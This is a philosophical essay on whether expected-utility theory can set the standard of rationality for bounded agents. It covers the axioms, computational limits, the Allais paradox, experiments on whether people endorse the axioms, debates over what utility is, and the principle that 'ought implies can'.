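# Standards of rationality for agents that cannot maximise expected utility

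## What does expected-utility theory require, and why can no limited agent fully comply?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Philosophers, economists and statisticians apply it to decisions such as whether to take a job, order a medical test or insure a house. Its central rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of the rule in 1738. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the modern form from a short list of conditions on an agent's preferences.

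No human or trained AI system decides this way in general. For many problems none could, because the calculation has more steps than any physical device can carry out. Some philosophers treat this as a fact about agents that does not count against the theory. Others conclude that the theory sets the wrong standard for bounded agents (those with limited time, memory, information or computing power), which include all known agents.

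### The formula and the axioms

The philosopher John Pollock worked on planning in artificial agents. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, sets out what the classical theory takes as given before it yields any answer. There has to be a set of alternative actions, and a set of possible outcomes that exclude one another and leave nothing out. The agent also needs the probability of each outcome given each action, and a number for how good each outcome is, its utility. The expected utility of an action A is then

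EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes O. A rational agent picks an action that no alternative beats on this measure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility is simply money, its expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A second gamble with the same prizes but a two-thirds chance of losing has an expected utility of ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0. The agent therefore prefers the first gamble to both the second gamble and not gambling, which is also worth 0. But utility need not equal money. Someone who needs that last €10 for the bus home might assign the loss a utility of −30. The first gamble's expected utility is then ½ × (−30) + ½ × 20 = −5, so it is rational to decline it. The rule constrains how the agent combines values and probabilities, but not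 what the agent values.

Why combine them by multiplying and adding, and not in some other way? Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer starts from preferences between prospects, a prospect being a list of outcomes with their probabilities. They imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, it finds P at least as good as R.
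- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some gamble between P and R, with a real chance of each, is exactly as good to it as Q.
- Independence: if the agent prefers P to Q, it also prefers a gamble that yields P with some probability and R otherwise to a gamble that yields Q with that same probability and R otherwise. The chance of R is common to both and makes no difference.

They proved a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

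The idea of the proof is simple enough to sketch. Take the best outcome and the worst, and give them the numbers 1 and 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between best and worst. Let the outcome's utility be the chance of the best in that gamble. By independence, the agent can swap every outcome in a prospect for its matching gamble without making the prospect better or worse. After all the swaps, only one big gamble between best and worst is left, and its chance of the best outcome turns out to be the prospect's expected utility. More chance of the best is better, so the agent ranks prospects by expected utility. (The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is for the zero and the degree on a thermometer.)

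The proof shows that an agent whose preferences fit a certain pattern acts *as if* it maximised expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who describes an agent this way already concedes that it is not really maximising.

An agent that was indifferent between everything would satisfy all four axioms without any deliberation. It is harder to have preferences that satisfy the axioms and also fit what the agent cares about and what its evidence supports. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory illustrates this difficulty because it covers the agent's beliefs as well as its choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, whereas Savage derived them, like the utilities, from the agent's preferences. Decision theorists call an agent coherent when both its beliefs and its choices satisfy the axioms.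 The ideal standard, for an agent with unlimited computation, is to have coherent probabilities and maximise expected utility.

Some critics reject the ideal for reasons that would apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges of this kind: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The usual response is to weaken an axiom, and completeness in particular has few passionate defenders. But weakening an axiom does not generally reduce the computation required. An agent that replaces one probability function with a set of them has, if anything, more to compute.

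### What kind of claim the theory makes

Economists often use expected utility descriptively, to predict what people will buy or insure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes this from the normative use, where the theory is an account of how people *should* decide. Researchers who study bounded rationality add a prescriptive use, which is to advise a particular kind of agent based on what it can manage.

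The encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between descriptive, normative and prescriptive work. A psychologist who studies how children add is doing descriptive work. Peano's axioms, the usual formal foundation for the natural numbers, are the normative standard because they determine which sums are right. A school curriculum is prescriptive. It has to be consistent with the axioms but also suit the abilities of seven-year-olds, so it would not teach addition by presenting the axioms. Children's wrong answers are not evidence against Peano's axioms. It is much less clear whether widespread incoherent preferences also fail to count against expected-utility theory, partly because it is still an open question whether the standards for human rationality fit into a set of axioms at all.

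What follows relies on a similar distinction from ethics. Act-utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and a common objection is that nobody can work out all the consequences before acting. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales replied that an account of what makes acts right is different from a method for picking them, so a person could accept the account and use a quite different method day to day. In the terms now common, he separated a standard of correctness (what makes an act or a procedure the right one, whether or not anyone can use it as a guide) from a decision procedure (the steps by which an agent arrives at an act).

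In any chess position, some move is at least as good as every other against perfect play, and the minimax method would find it by working backwards from every way the game could end. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", observed that the method would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. So players rely on memorised openings, rules of thumb and a few moves of lookahead. A move can be the best even if nobody can find it, but it would be strange to call a player irrational for missing it.

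That reluctance rests on "ought implies can", the principle that an agent is required to do only what it is able to do. A bystander who cannot lift a ten-ton truck, for example, has no duty to lift it off the man underneath. How the principle applies depends on what "can" means, since a chess player can push the winning pawn without being able to find out that it wins. But if some version of the principle holds for rational choice, the size of the calculation is an objection to the theory as well as a practical difficulty for people trying to apply it.

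### How large the calculation is

Coherence of belief requires, at a minimum, that an agent not be certain of several things that cannot all be true. The textbook way to check this is with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the simple statements that make up the beliefs. The beliefs pass if at least one combination makes them all true. Each additional simple statement doubles the number of lines, so a table for 140 statements has 2^140 lines, or about 1.4 × 10^42.

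The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made this calculation famous in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for twenty billion years, then the estimated age of the universe. A belief system containing 138 logically independent propositions would already be too much for it. ("Independent" has to apply to the simple statements. Beliefs that were all logically independent of each other would be consistent from the start, with nothing to check.)

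The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells the example with 140 beliefs, but mistakenly describes the 1.4 × 10^42 items as *pairs* of beliefs. This is misleading because 140 beliefs form only 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 pairs, which a person could check in about four working weeks at one minute per pair. But checking pairs isn't enough. "The key is in the drawer or the coat", "the key is not in the drawer" and "the key is not in the coat" are consistent two at a time but contradictory together. The 1.4 × 10^42 items are combinations of any size, and their number doubles with each added belief.

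Cherniak's figure rules out only one procedure, the truth table, which is about the crudest test of consistency there is. Modern software often settles far larger problems in seconds by exploiting their structure. No known method is fast on every case. Such a method exists only if P equals NP, which means roughly that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes, this remains a conjecture. The claim that every general procedure is impractical therefore rests on a well-supported guess. Real beliefs also involve "all", "some" and relations between things, which truth tables can't analyse. If beliefs can combine these freely, a theorem Alonzo Church published in 1936 implies that no algorithm can test every set of them for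 consistency.

People make mistakes even when the numbers are far from astronomical. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, attributes many of these lapses to how memory works. Short-term memory holds about six items, and a person can draw inferences or notice conflicts only among the items held there. Everything else is in long-term memory, sorted roughly by topic. In one of his examples, a man called Smith knows that flames ignite petrol and that the match in his hand has a flame. He doesn't want to die, yet he looks into a petrol tank by the light of the match. Cherniak's explanation is that Smith stores the belief about petrol with his ideas about starting fires, but at that moment is thinking of the match as a way to see in the dark, so he doesn't connect the two.

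Preferences can become intransitive in the same way. Someone may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a only because they never considered the three comparisons together. A memory that did not sort beliefs would not clearly be better, because the sorting that keeps Smith's beliefs apart also lets him find a fact without searching through everything he knows.

Pollock's calculation concerns choices instead of beliefs. A person might make 300 decisions in a week. If each has just two options, there are 2^300 possible plans for the week, or about 2 × 10^90. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, which is smaller. Contingency plans, such as calling a taxi if the car won't start, increase the total further.

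The argument from this count also requires the premise that the decisions interact. If the 300 decisions were independent, the agent could take them one at a time, evaluate 600 options in all, and end up with the best plan. Pollock gives good examples of how decisions interact. A delivery robot with a low battery would do best to recharge before dropping off its package. But if it picks a cheap charging station across town, where it has other errands to fill the afternoon, it may do better to deliver the package first.

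In another of his cases, an agent has a ton of gold and a ton of silver to move, and a truck rated for one ton. If the agent compares only single actions, overloading the truck can rank first despite the risk to its springs, because every other single trip leaves half the cargo behind. Making two trips would be better, but that is not a single action, so the agent has to compare combinations of actions. Many interacting problems have enough structure for a clever method to skip most of the combinations. A real week surely has some structure, but there is no guarantee that it has enough.

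Pollock also argued that, outside toy problems, "the optimal plan" isn't well defined. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1 or office 2, and office 1 is slightly better. Then "office 2, and afterwards recharge the battery" beats plain "office 1", but loses to "office 1, and afterwards recharge the battery". Adding a worthwhile errand can nearly always reverse a comparison in this way, so hardly any plan that is limited in scope is the best one. The natural fix is to compare only plans that cover everything the agent will ever do, which makes "optimal" well defined but the search enormously bigger.

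Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, concluded that even if one could define optimal plans, it would be unreasonable to require agents to find them. This is hard to dispute as a claim about procedures. But a follower of Bales can accept it and still hold that the best plan is the *right* plan, whether or not an agent finds it. To conclude that the best plan is not the standard because no agent can find it, one needs something like "ought implies can", in a form that covers finding a plan as well as carrying it out.

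### Agents that training produced

Cherniak wrote mostly about people, and Pollock about machines that somebody would design, such as a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet. Pollock wanted to settle the theory of rational decision before building the planner. That order assumes a designer who writes down how the machine decides.

No one writes out the decision procedure of a learned agent, such as a large language model, and the agent doesn't choose it. Training produces it by adjusting a great many numerical settings until the outputs score well. The people who train the model can change the data or the scoring and see what results, which gives them much less control than editing a line of code. Humans are partly in the same position, since nobody chooses the structure of their own memory, but a forgetful person can at least decide to use a checklist. A language model can also follow a checklist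 if its instructions contain one, though its readiness to do so is itself a product of training.

In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock asked what to do "given that I am who I am", cognitive limitations included, and set aside what an ideal agent would do. Defenders of the ideal standard think that what an ideal agent would do still determines what counts as rational. Others keep the maximising test but, as in bounded optimality, apply it to the agent's whole program instead of to each act. The dispute comes down to whether the norm of maximising expected utility still holds even though no actual agent meets it, and what anyone may demand of a limited agent's decision procedure when it cannot be the full calculation.

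## Does a norm lapse when agents do not behave as the theory describes?

Defenders of expected-utility theory say that experiments in which people break its axioms count against it as a description of human choice, but not as a norm. Their logic is sound, because a requirement can hold even if nobody meets it, just as drivers who speed do not show that the speed limit is wrong. But the norm's authority may depend on something about the people it applies to, such as what they would accept after thinking it over, and then facts about those people could undermine it.

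### Allais's gambles and Savage's second thoughts

The best-known violation came from one of the theory's founders. During a lunch break at a Paris symposium in May 1952, the economist Maurice Allais put two choices to Leonard Savage. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give them with the dollar prizes that Savage later used. In the first choice the options are:

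- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.

In the second they are:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. No assignment of utilities makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. Let winning nothing have utility 0, the smaller prize utility u and the larger prize utility v. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires u > 0.10v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires the reverse, 0.10v > 0.11u.

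Savage did not give up the theory. He looked at the choices again, this time as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks. If those tickets are ignored, both choices are between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the sure money, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He was applying what he called the sure-thing principle. If someone prefers one act to another on the assumption that a certain event happens, and is indifferent between them on the assumption that it doesn't, they should prefer the first act overall, as long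 as the event is a real possibility. The principle plays the same role in Savage's system as the independence axiom does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

After changing his mind about a choice that violated his axioms, Savage wrote that he had "corrected an error". He wanted the axioms mainly as a check on the consistency of his own decisions, so he was using them as intended when he found the violation. According to Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014), Allais instead treated every axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, which is why the two sides never agreed.

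Savage's own account leaves a gap, though, because inconsistency shows that at least one of two preferences has to go, but not which one. Savage could equally have restored consistency by switching to Gamble 2. To explain why his first preference for Gamble 4 was the mistake, he gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is inclined to add a radio, which would bring the bill to $2,228.41, because the difference looks trifling next to those sums. But if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage concluded that the man's first inclination, to add the radio, was the error.

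Dietrich and colleagues attribute both cases to the same psychological tendency to see a difference as smaller when it is set beside a large quantity. A 90% chance of nothing seems hardly worse than an 89% chance, while a 1% chance of nothing seems much worse than no chance of it. The ticket table draws attention to the second comparison, and the original wording of Gambles 3 and 4 draws attention to the first. Savage never explained why the preferences people form with the table should override those they form with the original wording.

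Someone who accepts the norm may still be unable to reason their way to satisfying it. The philosopher John Broome argues that reasoning can form new attitudes from old ones but cannot remove an attitude. On this view, Savage could reason his way to a preference for Gamble 3, but he could not reason away his earlier preference for Gamble 4, which consistency also required him to lose. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that an automatic process must have removed it, though he still found the old choice somewhat intuitively appealing. Someone else might follow the same argument and still have the old preference.

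### What people accept after hearing the arguments

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments did much to discredit expected utility as a description of behaviour, but in 1979 they thought that people normally correct anomalies in their choices once they notice them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa turned this idea into a test, defining behaviour as rational for a person who does not want to change it after seeing it analysed. By this test, the theory succeeds as a norm if people change their choices after hearing the case for the axioms, but people who understand that case and carry on as before are not being irrational.

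A defender could reject the test and say that a norm binds people whether or not they accept it. But that reply is awkward for followers of Savage, who recommended the sure-thing principle partly because hardly any other principle of decision is so readily accepted.

Tversky had already run a version of the test with Paul Slovic in 1974. They gave 29 people a pair of choices like Allais's. Those who had broken the axiom then read a Savage-style argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read an Allais-style argument for breaking it. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the axiom was still the most common response. The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments that met modern standards have supported the result.

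A different design gave Savage more support. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed people six axioms as abstract rules, using coloured circles in place of lotteries. Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them, with real money at stake, or make it themselves. They accepted the standard axioms about 85% of the time. To check that people weren't simply accepting any rule they were shown, the researchers included reversed axioms, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", which people accepted only about 10% of the time.

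Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers pointed out the conflicts, people changed their lottery choices in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases they kept both, knowingly endorsing an axiom that their choices broke. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students reconsider hypothetical choices about retirement investments, and on average the second choices also fitted almost all the axioms better.

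Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms. Almost any sensible rule looks attractive next to an absurd one, and only people who had both accepted an axiom and broken it got a chance to revise. So they dropped the reversed axioms, let everybody revise everything, and picked lotteries where a person might have a reason to break the rule. In one of their examples the payoffs depend on which of four states comes about:

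| | State 1 (18%) | State 2 (20%) | State 3 (42%) | State 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for Lottery 2. The rule of stochastic dominance therefore favours Lottery 1. Yet anyone who picks Lottery 1 and lands in state 4 gets nothing, when they would have got €30 from Lottery 2. In an earlier experiment with the same pattern of payoffs, 42% of 90 people chose Lottery 2.

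Under these conditions, acceptance of the axioms ranged from about 40% to over 80%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person stuck to it and ended up rejecting the axiom. By that measure, nearly 70% of the clear-cut violations were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom tested except stochastic dominance. This includes branch independence, the principle people often violate in Allais's gambles. These figures leave out the roughly half of participants who did not fall clearly into one category, and the lotteries were chosen to make violations tempting.

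The experiments disagree less than the headline percentages suggest. People like the axioms as abstract rules, but many also find good reasons for exceptions when they look at particular gambles. The rate of endorsement can therefore depend on whether a researcher emphasises the rules or the gambles. Gilboa's test relies on each person having a single considered view, but many people may have one view of the rules and another of the gambles.

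Another way to find out which answers careful thought leads to is to look at who gives the textbook ones. In studies they reviewed in 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave students many of the classic reasoning problems and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. On most of the problems, students with higher scores gave the textbook answer more often. Stanovich and West argued that this would be odd if the textbook norm were simply the wrong one for the task. They were more willing to doubt the norm where the correlation disappeared or reversed, as it did for some problems about probabilities.

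The correlation between students' ability and their adherence to the norms is some evidence for the norms, but able students may also have had more lessons in the approved methods. Stanovich and West attribute part of the gap to limited computing capacity. If they are right, the correlation shows who can carry out a demanding procedure, but not whether people who can't should try to.

In an online follow-up, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong, were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. These people may have made more careless errors and so had more to correct, or they may have been more willing to follow a rule they had already accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the result as only suggestive.

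If considered judgement has any weight, this evidence bears on the norm, and it counts more against independence and related axioms than against dominance. But the objection has little to do with bounded agents. Comparing four gambles in a three-column table takes a minute or two, and a person who does so and still prefers Gambles 1 and 4 isn't short of time or memory. The objection would apply equally to an agent with unlimited computing power.

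An objection of this kind also does not depend on experiments or on how many people agree with it. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that an agent with no relevant information can only choose its starting probabilities arbitrarily. They think it is more rational for the agent to admit that it lacks the information than to pretend to have it.

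### Are the norms drawn from the people they judge?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that no experiment *could* show ordinary people to be irrational. He modelled his argument on linguistics, where a grammarian works out the rules of English from what native speakers find acceptable. Speakers make slips when they are tired or distracted, but the slips don't show that they lack competence in English, because their settled judgements fix the rules. Cohen thought that norms of reasoning have the same source, because we can build them only from our intuitions about which inferences are good, adjusted to fit together. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions, so the norm and the ability match. Any errors in the laboratory must therefore come from inattention, a misleading question, missing education or an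 experimenter who applied the wrong norm.

If Cohen were right, expected-utility theory would have no authority beyond our intuitions, which it would only summarise. A steady and widespread preference for Gambles 1 and 4 would make it a bad summary, just as a grammar book is wrong if it forbids what every fluent speaker says.

Edward Stein replied in *Without Good Reason* (1996) that even if norms of reasoning start from intuitions, we also draw on probability theory, philosophical argument and psychological findings about where intuitions go wrong when we work out how to reason. Philosophers call the result a wide reflective equilibrium, whereas a narrow one only brings intuitions and rules into line with each other. Because a wide equilibrium takes in these other sources, the final norms need not match the way ordinary people are disposed to reason.

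The gambler's fallacy shows why the difference matters. After a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, many people feel that tails is due, and some will defend the feeling if challenged. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that a rule like this could pass the narrow test, since it may fit with everything else the person finds plausible. It fails a wider test, because probability theory explains why past tosses don't affect the next one. The comparison with grammar fails here, because acceptance by all English speakers would make a construction correct English, but universal acceptance of the gambler's fallacy wouldn't change the coin's chance of landing tails.

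Probability is a favourable case for Stein, because the results of coin tosses can show that the gambler is wrong. It is harder to show that someone is wrong to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, since both preferences are about one's own money and no observed frequency contradicts them. Cohen's argument therefore still has some force for the axioms about preference, because it counts people's stable intuitions, alongside arguments like Savage's, as evidence about what those norms are. But it does not show that people *cannot* be systematically wrong, as Cohen needed it to.

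His conclusion would not help bounded agents much in any case. Most people who lose a game of chess agree that they missed a better move, so their intuitions include a standard they often fail to meet.

### Which utilities is an incoherent agent supposed to maximise?

Many economists hold that utility is just the numbers that the representation theorem constructs from coherent preferences. On their view, the numbers summarise those preferences and don't measure anything in the agent's head. Savage leaned this way too, since he wanted preferences to be something an observer could in principle infer from decisions.

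Someone who prefers Gambles 1 and 4 has preferences that no utility function fits. If utility is only what the theorem constructs, that person has no utilities, and so no expected utility to maximise. The norm "maximise your expected utility" then seems to apply only to agents that satisfy the axioms, and they cannot break it, because whatever they prefer counts as having the highest expected utility.

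This argument does not undermine the axioms, because a person who violates them still has preferences and can meaningfully be told to make them transitive. It does undermine the idea that maximising is a further requirement on top of coherence. Coherence alone gives little guidance, as Savage's case showed. Dietrich and colleagues describe a person who takes x over y, y over z and z over x. To make these preferences transitive, the person must change at least one of the choices, but the axiom does not specify which.

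The solution is to treat utility as something real, such as the strength of a desire, which an agent can have whether or not its choices are coherent. Suppose that someone wants the $2,500,000 exactly twice as much as the $500,000, with getting nothing assigned a utility of 0, the smaller prize 1 and the larger prize 2. Gamble 1 is then worth 1, while Gamble 2 is worth 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.09. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.20. So this person ought to take Gambles 2 and 4. If they take Gambles 1 and 4 instead, we can use the theory to identify the first choice as the mistake, which we could not do with the axioms alone.

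If utilities are real strengths of desire, the representation theorem no longer justifies the expected utility formula. It shows that coherent preferences fit *some* set of numbers, but not that those numbers match the agent's strengths of desire. An agent whose desires already have definite strengths can still ask why they should multiply the strength of their desire for each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

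The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a rival rule that lets agents care about how risk is spread across outcomes. An agent starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible further improvement, weighted by some function of the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight is the chance itself, the rule gives expected utility. A cautious agent might use the square of the chance, which shrinks small chances a great deal and near-certainties only a little.

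With the same desires as before, Gamble 1 is still worth 1. Gamble 2 offers a 99% chance of at least the smaller prize and a 10% chance of improving on it by one more unit, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and Gamble 4 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This agent picks Gambles 1 and 4, as Savage first did. It has definite desires, applies a definite rule to them, and breaks the independence axiom on purpose. To show that it is irrational, a defender of the axiom needs an argument that does not already assume expected utility theory. One candidate is that agents who break the axioms can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off for certain.

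The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2016 that neither reading of utility suits every purpose. He thought it better to treat people's utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real when explaining what they do. But he thought the theory needed the constructed reading to say how people should choose, because the theorem supports the norm only on that reading. A defender of the ideal standard would like both the direction real desires provide and the justification the theorem provides, but it isn't clear that anyone can have both.

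Violations therefore do affect the norm here, but indirectly. The axioms remain requirements, but because agents violate them, anyone who defends "maximise expected utility" must say what utility is. If they define it so that incoherent agents have something to maximise, they also need a new argument that those agents should maximise it.

### Can research on reasoning do without norms, or supply its own?

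The psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argued in 2011 that researchers on human thinking should stop grading people against norms. Tomat (2024) reports in *Bridging the Gap Between the Normative and the Descriptive* that part of their reason is David Hume's observation that no statement about what ought to be follows from premises that are only about what is. They also raised what they called the arbitration problem, which is that several norms often fit the same task and researchers have no clear way to choose between them.

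A well-known example is Peter Wason's card task. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, brown and red. People have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule "if there is an even number on one side, the other side is red". The logically correct choice is the 8 and the brown card, because only those could reveal an even number without red behind it. Most people choose the 8 and the red card, which is a mistake by the standard of logic. But Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people are looking for the cards with the highest expected gain in information, and by that standard the common answer is reasonable.

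Elqayam and Evans concluded that psychologists should describe how people reach their answers without judging how well they do. Their advice is about how to do psychology, and it does not imply that people have no obligation to maximise expected utility. They accepted that norms have their place elsewhere. The gap between *is* and *ought* even protects the theory, because findings about how people decide cannot overturn the norm on their own.

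Even as advice to psychologists, the proposal to set norms aside met resistance. Markus Knauff and Wolfgang Spohn agree that one can't infer an *ought* from an *is* or the other way round, but they consider the normative perspective indispensable for research on rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why it might be. If a child looks at 2 and 3 and writes 23, a psychologist can call this a failed addition only by assuming that the child meant to add rather than to write the digits side by side. Describing someone as adding brings in the rules of arithmetic. Similarly, describing a choice as a biased judgement of probability presupposes a right answer, even if the psychologist blames no one for the bias.

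Gerd Gigerenzer, by contrast, tries to derive norms from empirical research in his programme of ecological rationality. He studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. One example is doing what most people around you do. He calls a heuristic ecologically rational when it fits the structure of the environment where a person uses it. He and the philosopher Thomas Sturm have argued that empirical work on this fit can establish what is rational, at least in some areas of reasoning.

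Koomen (2024), in the master's thesis *Deliberating in the world*, objects that the norm was assumed from the start. The finding is that a certain heuristic gives accurate answers quickly and with little information. Concluding that people ought to use it requires the further premise that people ought to get accurate answers efficiently. Koomen argues that Gigerenzer and Simon both treat efficiency as an obvious criterion of rationality without defending it, although Simon conceded that an *ought* cannot be derived from an *is* alone.

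In Koomen's example, Daniel is shopping for a soft, warm sweatshirt. He could compare everything in the shop, or he could buy the first one that is soft and warm enough. If he would rather have a decent sweatshirt now than the best one after an hour of agonising, that preference makes the shortcut sensible. A surgeon choosing between two donor organs, however, might reasonably give up a lot of time for a small gain in accuracy.

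Gigerenzer could accept this and reply that the norms were always conditional: if you want accuracy and also want to save effort, you should use this heuristic in this environment. That seems a fair reply, and he could make it without giving up any of the empirical findings. But speed and accuracy often conflict, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up to save an hour, and a utility function represents exactly this kind of trade-off. Ecological rationality therefore leaves open the question that expected-utility theory is meant to answer, even if its heuristics perform very well.

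Koomen prefers a more modest position based on the work of the philosopher Jennifer Morton, who treats norms of rationality as stable habits and judges each habit by how well it generally serves the agent's ends. Such a norm depends on psychology for its content, because psychology shows which habits people can form and what those habits achieve, but its authority comes from the agent's ends.

Of these four arguments, only Elqayam and Evans's leaves the norm unchallenged and concerns just its use in explaining behaviour. Considered judgement counts against particular axioms, especially independence. The question about utility counts against the command to maximise, but not against the axioms. Cohen's argument treats ordinary intuitions as evidence about the norm, though they don't settle it. None of these arguments depends on agents being limited. Savage could change his choice over Gambles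 3 and 4 once he saw the table, but no table would enable anyone to compare 2^300 plans for the week, so excusing an agent from that comparison requires an appeal to what the agent is able to do.

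## Which kind of "can" does "ought" imply?

The principle that ought implies can offers a short route from the limits of real agents to the conclusion that expected-utility theory asks too much of them:

1. Agents ought to maximise expected utility.
2. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it.
3. Limited agents cannot maximise expected utility.
4. So limited agents are not required to maximise expected utility.

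The conclusion contradicts step 1, as critics of the theory intend. Anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3 has to give up step 1, at least for limited agents. But the argument is valid only if "can" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3.

Suppose a safe holds €1,000 and opens with a six-digit code. Its truthful owner says the code is the six digits of pi starting at a certain position, too far out for the agent to compute them before the offer ends. The agent cares only about money and gets one try, which costs €1.

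An ideal agent with the same evidence knows every digit of pi, so it knows that the code is, say, 481205. For this agent, trying is worth 1,000 − 1 = 999. To the limited agent, all million possible codes are equally likely. Its best guess is worth 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 − 1 = −0.999, so it should walk away, even though it is physically able to enter 481205.

This differs from ordinary ignorance because the evidence already settles the code, and the limited agent lacks only the time to work it out. If the owner had drawn the code at random, the ideal agent would walk away too, since more computing would not make up for the missing evidence.

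### Doing it, finding it and doing it every time

In one sense the limited agent can open the safe. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) looks for the sense of "can" that decision theory needs by comparing someone who falls out of a helicopter with a hiker at a junction. The person falling will hit the ground whatever they think or want, but which way the hiker turns depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires. Schwarz proposes that an agent can do something if some decision available to it would bring that about. A decision is available if the agent would have made it, given suitably different beliefs or desires. The limited agent meets this test because it would have entered 481205 if it had somehow come to believe that this was the code.

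But the agent cannot *find* the act that opens the safe, because it cannot work out from what it knows, in the time it has, that the number is 481205. A lucky guess would open the safe, but the agent would not have worked out the number.

Being able to find the best act in one case is also different from being able to do so reliably over many choices. Suppose that computing a code in the example now takes an hour, and that the agent has twenty safes with offers that all end in an hour. It can find the code to any one safe, but not to all twenty.

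Which of these abilities matters depends on what the norm is about. Suppose it is a standard of correctness for acts, so that the right act is the one an ideal agent with the same evidence would rank highest. The limited agent then needs only the ability to perform that act, which it has. Step 3 is therefore false in the safe case, and the argument fails. This reading has the odd result that an agent that sensibly walks away acts wrongly, while one that spends a euro on a hunch and happens to enter 481205 acts rightly. A follower of Bales can accept both verdicts.

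If the norm is instead a decision procedure, which tells the agent to work out the best option and take it, the agent must be able to find that option. Step 3 then holds in the safe example, and the limited agent has no duty to open the safe. But this excuse applies only when the agent cannot find the answer, so it does not excuse someone who faces Allais's gambles with Savage's table in front of them and time to think.

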